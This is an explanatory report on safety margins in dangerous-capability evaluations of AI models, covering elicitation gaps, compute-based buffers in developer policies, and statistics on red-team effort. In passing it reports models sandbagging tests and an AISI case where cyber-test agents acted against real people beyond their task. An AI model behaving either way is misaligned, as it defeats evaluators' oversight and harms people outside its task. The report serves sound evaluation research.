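# Effort-based elicitation allowances and numeric safety margins in AI capability evaluation

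## Why a test score needs room for error

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The usual subjects are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research done by a model on its own. AI developers run these evaluations on their own models, usually before a release, and government institutes and independent organisations run others. The results inform decisions about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.

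Capability evaluations differ from safety evaluations, which Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines as measures of propensity, meaning how a model tends to respond when a request could lead to harm. A model that refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen does well on a safety evaluation, but the refusal hinders a capability evaluation because testers want to learn whether the model knows the answer. Capability testers therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse harmful instructions.

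How dangerous a skill is depends on who can use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a gate to represent the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder to represent the money, expertise and materials that the actor already has. A model may add some of the missing rungs. It may give little help to a novice with no laboratory but considerable help to a state programme that has one.

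Scores come in several units. Some tests count the share of tasks that a model solves. Others estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Others measure human uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The choice of measure can affect how capable a model appears. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself.

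Evaluators compare the score with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists such thresholds as a standard part of developers' published policies. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, explains that some policies prescribe a set of safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the risk with safeguards in place.

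European rules also attach consequences. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code, published in July 2025, that developers can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. A score below the threshold can spare a developer these measures, so its accuracy matters a great deal.

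### What a low score leaves open

A capability test gives clearer evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that breaks into a test network can break into at least that network, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found how to bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that an evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper one, because nobody has a principled method for telling when testers have got the best out of the model.

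Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. Testers rewrite prompts, supply tools, let the model make more attempts, or fine-tune it (train it further on a narrow set of examples). They may also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in steps. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what the model could do with better elicitation.

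The gap between a model's score and its ability can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of buffer overflows, a type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. That model is now several generations old. Barnett and Thiergart also think later models may depend less on scaffolds, because developers may train them directly for such work, though they call this prediction very uncertain. So although the example shows that a model can score 5% on tasks it is able to complete in full, the size of the jump is a poor guide to the gap in a current model.

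*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, argues that a claim about capability is really a claim about one testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited that capability.

### Where the error comes from

A safety margin is the room that evaluators leave between a model's measured capability and the threshold, to cover error and later gains. The European Commission's text requires a margin that accounts for, among other things, under-elicitation and "capability improvements after the time of assessment". (It also calls for room in case safeguards fail, which is separate from what the model can do.) Later improvements can come from outsiders or from the developer. Counting these separately gives three sources of error: under-elicitation, later improvements by outsiders, and later improvements by the developer.

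The simplest source of error is weak elicitation during the test. In its March 2024 guidelines for evaluators, METR describes "spurious failures", which are failed runs that have an easily fixed cause and are weak evidence of the model's ability. In one example, the software around the model accidentally cuts off the task instructions. Testers may also run out of time, choose a poor scaffold, or face a model that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In all these cases, the score can understate what the model could do on the day of the test.

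Outsiders may then do better than the testers did. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can fine-tune the model. METR notes that even when the weights stay secure, a widely available model has many users trying many different approaches, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompts and tools might achieve. This error grows with time. The Frontier Model Forum notes that techniques often improve rapidly after a release, so users may draw out abilities some months later that no one could at launch. It advises developers to leave "buffer room for technique improvement", to treat results as valid for a limited period, or both.

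For models with open weights, there is some direct evidence of what outsiders can gain by removing safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares models' dangerous capabilities with safeguards intact and with them removed. The difference grew with model size in both families studied, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but the paper cautions that two families are too few to establish a general pattern. It also estimates dangerous capability indirectly, by combining a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions with its score on harmless ones.

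Between scheduled tests, the developer may train the model further or find a better training method that yields more ability from the same computing power. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways a testing schedule can fail as a result. The gap between a warning sign and the dangerous ability may be smaller than the developer assumed, so that the model crosses it between tests. Or the ability may appear without any warning sign. More frequent testing helps with the first problem but not the second.

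A remedy for one source of error does not fix the others. Fixing a bug in the test software does not account for a better scaffold that someone publishes later. Retesting every few months limits how long the developer's own improvements can go unmeasured, but the developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

### Score plus allowance

The basic rule is short. The claim that a model is below the threshold holds only if

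measured score + allowance < threshold,

where the allowance covers whichever of the three errors the claim is supposed to survive. A claim about the model today, in the hands of its developer, needs a smaller allowance than a claim about the next six months on the open market.

In an invented example, experts build a test of 100 network-intrusion tasks and decide that a model able to solve 60 of them needs stronger safeguards. A new model solves 42. The evaluators think they may have missed up to 5 points through weak elicitation, that outsiders might find another 8 within six months, and that the developer's own work might add 6 before the next test. Adding these allowances to the score gives 61, so the evaluators cannot support the claim that the model stays below the threshold, even though it scored 18 points under it.

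Suppose the evaluators now spend two more weeks on elicitation. The table shows the original result and two possible results of the extra work.

| | First result | Extra work finds 4 points | Extra work finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 42 | 46 | 42 |
| Missed during the test | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Gains by outsiders | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Developer's improvements | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 61 | 61 | 58 |
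| Below the threshold of 60? | No | No | Yes |

If the extra work raises the score by 4 points, the allowance falls by 4 and the total stays the same. If it doesn't raise the score, the evaluators have some reason to think that less remains to be found, and the claim holds. How much less is a judgement, so someone has to defend the figure of 2. It would be a mistake to raise the score to 46, describe the elicitation as thorough, and drop the allowance, because the model would then appear to be 14 points clear of the threshold. If the score had risen by 15 points over the fortnight, that would have been evidence that the original guess of 5 was far too low, and a reason to worry about how much it would rise in a third week.

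Real allowances are more complicated than this. Outsiders may later discover the same scaffold that the testers missed, and simple addition would then count it twice. A ten-point gain may also be much easier from a low score than from a high one. The allowances should be near the high end of what the evaluators find plausible, because a middle estimate will be too low about half the time.

The exact size of the allowance matters less the further a score is from the threshold. A model that solved 8 of the 100 tasks would pass with any allowance below 52, so choosing 19 or 25 would not change the result. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about modest gains over an earlier model. It says that even a significant measurement error is tolerable far from a threshold, but that a small improvement may be meaningful close to one.

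### Closing the gap and covering what remains

Evaluators can use extra effort to raise the measured score, which shrinks the elicitation gap, or to help estimate the gap that remains. Only the estimate is a safety margin in the strict sense, because it alone leaves room between the score and the threshold.

In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare at the end of a test that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They should separately declare that any safety margin they calculated is large enough that the projected capability will not significantly underestimate the true one. An evaluator could honestly make the first declaration without any basis for the second. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

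The one important exception is when evaluators put more skill, time and money into the test than the reference adversary ever could. This is the attacker or user whose resources they usually try to match or exceed. The measured score is then already higher than anything the adversary will achieve, and the surplus effort works as a margin. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning in principle for human misuse. Evaluators might have a helpful-only model, or the ability to fine-tune, when attackers have neither. But the advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay secure, and it may not exist against a state with large resources. It also doesn't help with a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

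Under the European Commission's text, developers must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misuse actors. A test that only matches them gives the score such an actor would get today, with no margin for the higher score the actor could get later with a better scaffold.

The argument also needs a specific adversary. The same text contains a good model of one, though it uses the model to set standards for protecting weights against theft. The adversary is about ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to one million euros. Developers seldom seem to be this specific about elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' policies, gave one policy half marks on this point because it lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use without connecting them to what a threat actor could do.

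Imitating an attacker can also be dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its test agents internet access during cyber evaluations to match an attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), some agents took sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

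Evaluators who rely on effort and judgement have four main ways to leave room for error. They can test for longer, giving the model more attempts and human testers more hours to probe it. They can have experts design the elicitation, choosing the prompts, tools and scaffolds and judging which failures were due to the set-up. They can fine-tune the model towards the dangerous skill to find out what a determined attacker with the weights might achieve. Or they can assume a further gain and add it to the result, as the invented evaluators did with their 5, 8 and 6 points. The first three mostly raise the score, and they count as margins only when the effort exceeds the reference adversary's. An assumed gain always counts as a margin, but its reliability depends on the judgement used to set it.

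This report uses "elicitation allowance" for all four. Evaluators seldom use the term and are more likely to speak of a buffer, a safety margin or thorough elicitation. The alternative is a numeric margin, which states the room for error as a quantity, such as a number of points on a test or a multiple of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). Some developers have tied such multiples to estimates of compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of a post-training improvement.

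## Numeric margins and the turn to judgement

The evaluators in the invented example had to guess that outsiders might gain 8 points and the developer 6. A numeric margin replaces such guesses with a calculation. Evaluators choose a capability score, work out how fast it has risen with training compute, and use that rate to calculate what a model trained with, say, six times as much compute would score.

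The calculation uses effective compute because raw compute doesn't account for improvements in training methods. The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), Anthropic's rules for which safeguards its models need, defined effective compute as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvements in training technique. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, a model trained with it has twice as much effective compute as raw compute. Anthropic proposed to infer effective compute from a model's performance, such as its cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.

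### Reading a margin off a curve

Suppose the developer in the earlier example has tested four models, each with four times the effective compute of the one before. They solved 12, 22, 32 and 42 of the 100 intrusion tasks. The score rises by 10 points with every fourfold increase, so the fitted line is

score = 12 + 10 × log₄(C),

where C is effective compute as a multiple of the smallest model's. A model with k times the effective compute of the latest one should score 42 + 10 × log₄(k). At six times, that comes to about 55, which is still under the threshold of 60. The line reaches 60 at about twelve times, so the evaluators could report that the model is a factor of 12 below the threshold.

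Margins expressed as multiples of compute have to be multiplied together, not added as points are. If the developer plans a fourfold scale-up and outsiders might find improvements worth another fivefold increase in compute, the evaluators need to allow for a 20-fold increase. Either change alone would leave the predicted score at 54 or less, but together they would raise it to about 64.

Real scores are noisy, and many lines can fit four of them, so a careful evaluator would use the steepest plausible one. A percentage score also can't rise above 100, so a straight line fails as scores approach that limit.

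### What a better scaffold is worth in compute

A new scaffold involves no training compute, so to count it in this kind of margin, evaluators need to express its effect as an equivalent increase in training compute, called the compute-equivalent gain. If a scaffold raises the latest model's score from 42 to 52, its compute-equivalent gain is 4, because four times the training compute would have had the same effect.

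Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They relied on published results rather than new experiments, and covered five kinds of technique: tool use, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and ways of generating training data. For each one, they estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same gain on a benchmark. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

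This is probably the source of AISI's often-repeated figure of five to twenty times. Most techniques exceeded five and some exceeded twenty, so the two numbers are not lower and upper bounds, and an evaluator who allows for twenty has not allowed for the worst case. Each estimate also concerns particular benchmarks, and researchers are more likely to publish techniques that work. A determined user could combine several techniques, though their effects may overlap. In the invented example, a gain of five leaves the predicted score at about 54 and a gain of twenty takes it to 64, so whether the model passes depends on which gain the evaluator assumes.

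The exchange rate was still unsettled in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* linked to Davidson's study without adopting its figures. The company measured elicitation improvements in calendar time, saying it had no metric that would estimate their impact more precisely. It described the search for a combined measure as ongoing research.

### METR's example protocol

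METR set out a fuller version of the calculation in a March 2024 example protocol for testing whether a model could do harm by acting on its own. METR wanted a procedure that a small team could complete in about a month on a few million dollars, and that relied as little as possible on a few people's judgement. It also wanted a continuous score, partly so that developers could state a safety buffer in the same units.

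METR sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled human. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and each later level covers tasks about four times as long. The shortest are quick questions and small pieces of code. The longest take a person 64 to 256 hours, such as finding a weakness in a network and writing a worm to exploit it. Evaluators run the model on each task, average the success rates within each level, and add the averages to get a total, L. The model's horizon in hours is then

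H = 4^L / 60.

In the simplest case, a model completes every task in levels 0, 1 and 2 and none above. Its L is 3, so the formula gives 4³, or 64 minutes, which is about where its successes stop. Real models fail some easy tasks and complete some hard ones, and the sum lets these cancel out. METR gives several illustrative profiles, two of which appear here.

| Level | Human time | Profile A | Profile B |
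|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0.20 |
| L | | 3.34 | 3.70 |
| H | | 1.7 hours | 2.8 hours |

For profile A, 4^3.34 is about 103 minutes, or 1.7 hours. Results can vary a lot between identical runs, so METR also tells evaluators to track the uncertainty. An evaluator who needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold should repeat the tests until the whole confidence interval is below it, or treat the model as above the threshold. Someone must also read the failed runs to rule out spurious failures.

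In the next step, evaluators apply the margin by adjusting the score for what the model might do after a scale-up, or after some number of months of further elicitation. They then compare the adjusted score with the threshold. METR suggested that experiments could establish how the horizon rises with effective compute or with elicitation effort. But it hadn't yet shown that the horizon rises smoothly with either, which it listed among the protocol's limitations, so evaluators had no curve from which to compute the margin.

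METR offered a deliberately cautious bound in the meantime. It thought storing the weights, using the model internally, deploying it, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm if the model's horizon was below one hour. The bound already includes the fourfold allowance, so nobody has to convert it into hours. METR chose the figure by judgement and said it could not yet defend a general rule for matching scores to safeguards.

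The bound is now of historical interest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, as updated in May 2026, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. That is at least sixteen times the limit, but the comparison is rough. The newer figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, while the limit applies to the sum over levels. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A model in this range needs either the adjustment that METR left for later or some other argument for its safety.

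### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic had already written a compute multiple into its own policy. Version 1.0 took effect in September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with required safeguards. Models at level 3 either substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model's abilities outran the safeguards in place.

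A model could pass the dangerous level between two tests. To guard against this, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to design tests that a model would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. If a model narrowly missed the trigger at one test, its effective compute could quadruple before the next. It would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous (6 ÷ 4), which left room for training to continue while the tests ran.

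Anthropic had separate rules for improvements made after training. It promised to test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools, and it counted a model as level 3 if techniques costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring out the dangerous ability. These rules limited how long a gain could go unmeasured, but the buffer left little room for such gains. A model that used its whole testing interval had a factor of 1.5 left, and Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they reviewed were worth more than a factor of 5. Anthropic did foresee that higher safety levels might need a larger buffer to account for the pace of work on these techniques.

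The link between the sixfold figure and the actual tests was weak. Anthropic gave five example tasks for autonomous abilities, each of which would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it triggered the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Anthropic said it chose "a conservative 50% threshold" to implement the buffer, but it showed no curve connecting that pass mark to a factor of six. Five tasks could hardly have supported such a curve, because each is worth 20 percentage points, whereas the difference between a fourfold and a sixfold increase in the invented example is about 3 points. Anthropic expected to replace these placeholder tasks, so this criticism applies to the published margin and not necessarily to the tests the company would have run.

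### From a multiple to an argument

Anthropic removed the sixfold buffer in version 2.0, in October 2024, along with the 1% figure. The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company had found that specific methods could become outdated as research moved on. It still hoped to state a precise buffer one day, but "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about its size. Anthropic replaced the buffer with two more general requirements, that testers match the effort expected of potential adversaries and that they give informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

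Version 2.2 kept the fourfold multiple, but only to determine when a model needed reassessment. Anthropic carried out a full assessment when a model showed a fourfold gain in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or when six months' worth of improved fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated. Neither condition specified how far below a threshold the model had to be. Version 1.0 had required a test every three months, and Anthropic lengthened the interval because the quarterly schedule had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over improving their methods.

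That distance became a matter of argument. Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It included some headroom in case someone stole the model, or modified it through one of Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. It didn't specify how much, and it described these future effects as very difficult to estimate. The burden of proof was a real safeguard, since Anthropic promised to treat the model as having passed the threshold if it could not make its case. But its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough.

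Version 3.0, from February 2026, contains no compute multiple for scheduling tests or setting a buffer. Anthropic instead publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, covering what its models can do, how they might cause harm and which safeguards are in place. It adds a separate discussion when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those in the last report.

| Version | What prompts an assessment | Room for error |
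|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | A sixfold buffer in effective compute |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | A fourfold rise, or six months of elicitation gains | An argument that the model is far enough below the threshold, with informal forecasts |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A report every three to six months, with additions for significantly more capable models | An argument about the overall level of risk |

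Difficulty measuring capabilities was one of several reasons for the rewrite. Anthropic (2026) also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that no company could implement alone. It had found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but it was unclear whether they had crossed it. In biology, its main example, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

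A compute multiple could not have resolved this, because a multiple is useful only while the test still separates stronger models from weaker ones. When a model passes nearly every task, the score has almost no room to rise, so the curve can't show what six times the effective compute would add.

Later versions brought back effective compute for a different purpose. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used it to define a threshold for automated AI research. One way to reach the threshold was for AI progress to run at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective scale-up of nine. Two such years of progress in one year would be a scale-up of 81, or nine times nine. This figure marks the dangerous rate of progress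 itself, with no safety margin below it.

Anthropic had to revise even this definition. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) discusses a case in which overall progress is steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, and it now also requires progress to be double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant AI help. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The other changes since February mostly concern a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, outside review, and who may read the full reports. The changelog doesn't mention a new buffer.

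### What a compute multiple assumes

Any such margin depends on smooth scaling. The line through 12, 22, 32 and 42 predicts 52 for the next model only if nothing changes in between. Some abilities can appear abruptly even when the skills behind them improve steadily. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and for simplicity that the model has the same chance at each. It completes the attack about 1% of the time at 80% per step, 12% at 90%, 36% at 95% and 67% at 98%. An evaluator who had seen only the first result would have little reason to expect the last. Scoring the steps separately gives earlier warning, but only if the evaluators know which steps matter and the model doesn't find another route.

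The exchange rate between elicitation and compute must also stay stable. A scaffold that lets a model check and correct its own work may not help a model too weak to recognise its mistakes, but may greatly help the next model. An evaluator who measured the gain on the weaker model would set the allowance close to zero just before it was needed. The rate may also fall if developers begin to train models directly to do what scaffolds used to help them do, as Barnett and Thiergart tentatively expect.

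The hardest assumption to defend is that the score tracks danger. METR acknowledged that the time a task takes a person is not a great measure of its difficulty for a model or of the risk it represents. In METR's own profiles, A and B have horizons of 1.7 and 2.8 hours, a difference of less than one level. But A never completes a task longer than 16 hours, while B completes a fifth of those that take a person 64 hours or more, a group that includes the worm. A broad average can also hide a sudden jump in one skill. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track effective compute across a weighted mixture of datasets in fields such as coding and science, so a sudden improvement in one stage of weapons work might barely change the total.

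Supporters of numeric margins can accept all of this and still prefer them, arguing that people can correct a wrong number but not a vague promise. If a developer commits to a sixfold buffer and a model crosses the threshold after a threefold scale-up, everyone can see that the buffer was too small. If the developer had promised only thorough elicitation and sufficient distance, it could say that the advance was surprising and maintain that it had kept its promise. Version 1.0 had procedures for such corrections. If the buffer proved larger than six, Anthropic would write new tests and publish the change before it resumed training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights, investigate, and revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.

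This is a good argument for numbers that somebody can measure. Outsiders could not measure the sixfold buffer as Anthropic published it, because they had no curve showing whether a 50% pass mark left a factor of six or a factor of two. Such a number helps them only if the developer also publishes the scores and the fit behind it. Corrections can also be self-serving. METR warned that developers who rewrite their tests after a model crosses a threshold may face intense pressure to produce the result they want.

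## Testing time and red-team effort as a buffer

A developer that has no scaling curve can still report how hard its red team (the testers who play the attacker) tried to get something dangerous out of the model. If skilled testers spent a long time trying and failed, an attacker with less skill and less time will probably fail too.

The red team's skill, time and access to the model must at least match the reference adversary's. The test must also resemble the real attack closely enough that failure in the test predicts failure in the attack, and the model must not improve afterwards. If any of these conditions fails, the argument doesn't hold, however many extra hours the red team spends.

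### A comparison of labour and skill

Joshua Clymer explains the reasoning in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. He uses the term "human-bounding elicitation" for work that puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. The developer can't test the adversary, so it tests a team that is at least as dangerous.

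Clymer limits the claim to a stationary deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Evaluators can then judge the elicitation by comparing the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. In his example, 100 full-time contractors play the role of lone-wolf terrorists. The team probably has more people than all such attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled.

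The same team of a hundred contractors would be less convincing against a stronger adversary. In two weeks of testing, it puts in about 50 person-months. The European Commission's model attacker, a team of about ten professionals, would put in 60 over six months, and would probably be more skilled. Extra people may not make up for the difference in skill, since a hundred generalists may miss a flaw that one specialist would notice in an afternoon.

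Google DeepMind researchers consider a similar standard in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which a cautious developer puts more "quality-weighted" effort into elicitation than an attacker would. They think this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could improve safety in other ways. They also see no clear point at which elicitation is complete, because a model's performance can always be raised further, and they leave open how much elicitation is enough.

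Clymer also warns that no developer can build a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community". Over a year or two, researchers will publish scaffolds and training methods that no red team has thought of. A lone attacker can use these, but the red team can too, so Clymer suggests repeating the tests as methods improve. Each round then covers a short period in which conditions stay roughly the same, provided the model stays on the developer's servers.

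A large team is also no protection against sandbagging, because all 100 contractors may record the same misleading failure.

### What 60 failures can support

Counting attempts gives a rough idea of how much more effort the testers need than the adversary. Suppose they make 60 independent attempts at an attack and every one fails. If each attempt had a chance p of succeeding, the chance of 60 straight failures would be (1 − p)^60. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this 5%:

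(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049.

The testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 5% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives nearly the same answer.

An adversary who made 200 attempts at a 5% success rate would almost certainly succeed at least once, since the chance of failing every time is less than 1 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 60 failures can't establish that. The table shows how many failures in a row the testers would need to put an upper limit on the adversary's overall chance of success, at 95% confidence.

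| Acceptable chance of success in 200 attempts | Highest success rate per attempt | Failed attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35% | about 860 |
| 10% | 0.053% | about 5,700 |
| 1% | 0.005% | about 60,000 |

By this standard, testers need to make far more attempts than the adversary will. If they make the same number and every attempt fails, they can conclude only that the adversary's overall chance of success is below 95%. To lower that bound to 10%, they need about 28 failures for every attempt the adversary will make.

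A 95% bound is strict, and an evaluator could reasonably use an average estimate instead. If every success rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing, then after n failures the chance that an adversary succeeds at least once in m attempts is

m / (n + m + 1).

For 60 failures and 200 attempts, this is about 77%. The testers would need about 1,800 failures to lower it to 10%. An evaluator who had good reason to think the attack was very hard could start from a lower estimate and would need fewer failures. Few human teams could make 1,800 serious attempts by hand, so counts this large are realistic mainly for automated runs.

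### Why attempts are not independent

These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts resemble one another, which can make the testers' evidence much weaker. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six approaches, and that each approach either works or doesn't. The testers then have six observations, and the upper bound rises from 5% per attempt to 39% per approach. A single bug in the test software could also make all 60 attempts fail.

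Repeated attempts help an adversary only so much, too. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested models on 85 high-school-level hacking puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. GPT-4o solved 30% of them with one attempt at each and 50% with ten. If every puzzle had offered the same 30% chance on every attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 97%. The model could solve some puzzles and not others, and trying again often didn't help.

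A determined adversary, however, would try to improve between attempts. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how much an attacker could gain by using a model to improve itself without outside help. They let an open-weight coding model revise its prompts after failed attempts, train on its own successes and redesign its workflow. With eight GPU-hours, they improved its performance on puzzles from the same collection by more than 40% relative to its baseline. An adversary who learns like this has a better chance on the 200th attempt than on the first, so a bound based on 60 identical runs would be too low. If the testers have also spent weeks learning from their mistakes, their failure is stronger evidence than failure in the same number of identical runs.

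The number of attempts an adversary gets depends on the target. Wei and colleagues point out that someone analysing a program on their own computer can start again as often as they like, whereas a login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. An attacker targeting the login page would have to practise elsewhere and might get only one real try. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker would probably fail on a single try but almost certainly succeed at least once in 200. Evaluators therefore need to decide which type of attack they are assessing before they can judge how much assurance 60 failed attempts provide.

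The speed of feedback also matters. A hacker usually knows at once whether an attack has worked and can move on to the next idea, while someone following a faulty laboratory protocol may lose weeks before discovering the error.

### What extra hours have bought

There is little published evidence on how scores rise with evaluators' hours. The closest is a plot by Turtayev and colleagues of their agent's score over the weeks they spent improving it. They gave the agent more tools, its full history and more turns, and prompted it to reason before each action. GPT-4o reached 92% with up to five attempts at each puzzle, up from 50% with ten attempts at the start. A version that used a stronger model for planning reached 95%. Better design therefore solved many puzzles that repeated attempts had not. But they used logs from the same benchmark to improve the agent, so some of the gain may not carry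 over to new tasks. They also found signs that the models had seen part of the benchmark in training.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a smaller gain. The institute spent two weeks of concentrated work on a leading model's system prompt, tools and agent design, which raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. The new scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that an unoptimised one needed. "Two weeks" could mean one engineer or ten, so the gain per person-hour is unknown from this result.

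METR (2024) found a smaller effect still. GPT-4 with a simple scaffold solved 30% of 195 tasks that METR had not used to develop its agents. The score rose to 38% after METR added tools, rewrote the prompts and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight actions at each step. The increase was not statistically significant, although the scaffolds represented roughly a year of METR's progress. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve a model dramatically once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had limited access for fine-tuning and had not tried many obvious techniques.

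The choice of tasks may explain part of the difference. METR measured whether its improvements carried over to new tasks, while Turtayev and colleagues tuned their agent to the benchmark they reported. An attacker with one target can tune to it, so the larger gain may be the better guide for some attacks. The models in both studies are now old, though, so the size of either gain may not apply to current ones.

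*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a 48-hour hacking contest with 20 challenges, which offers a rare comparison of teams that put in very different amounts of work. One team had spent about 500 developer-hours on its agent and another had spent 17. Palisade Research, Petrov and Volkov's own organisation, entered Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, with a prompt for this kind of contest. All three entries solved 19 challenges. Palisade also entered an agent based on the design from the earlier puzzle study, which Petrov and Volkov say took five weeks of elicitation, but it solved only 14.

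The challenges may have been too easy to separate the best entries. In a harder contest the following week, the 500-hour agent solved 20 of 62 and Claude Code solved 5. But about two-thirds of those challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not built its software for that. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how much the other team's 500 hours helped.

None of these studies held the model and tasks fixed while measuring how the score changed with person-hours. Without such data, an evaluator who has spent 300 hours on a model can't estimate from evidence how much another 100 hours would raise the score.

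### Deciding when to stop

A fixed number of days is the easiest stopping rule to check. The European Commission's text gives 20 business days as an example, and METR's *Resources* describes its elicitation guidelines as work a small team could hopefully complete in a month. Such a rule prevents testers from stopping early because they like the result. But it doesn't account for team size, and time lost to broken software counts toward the total.

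Person-hours suit Clymer's comparison better, because evaluators can compare them with the hours an adversary might spend. But an expert's hour and a beginner's still count equally. By this measure, an agent that took 500 hours of work in the first hacking contest would have seemed about 30 times as thorough as one that took 17, though both got the same score.

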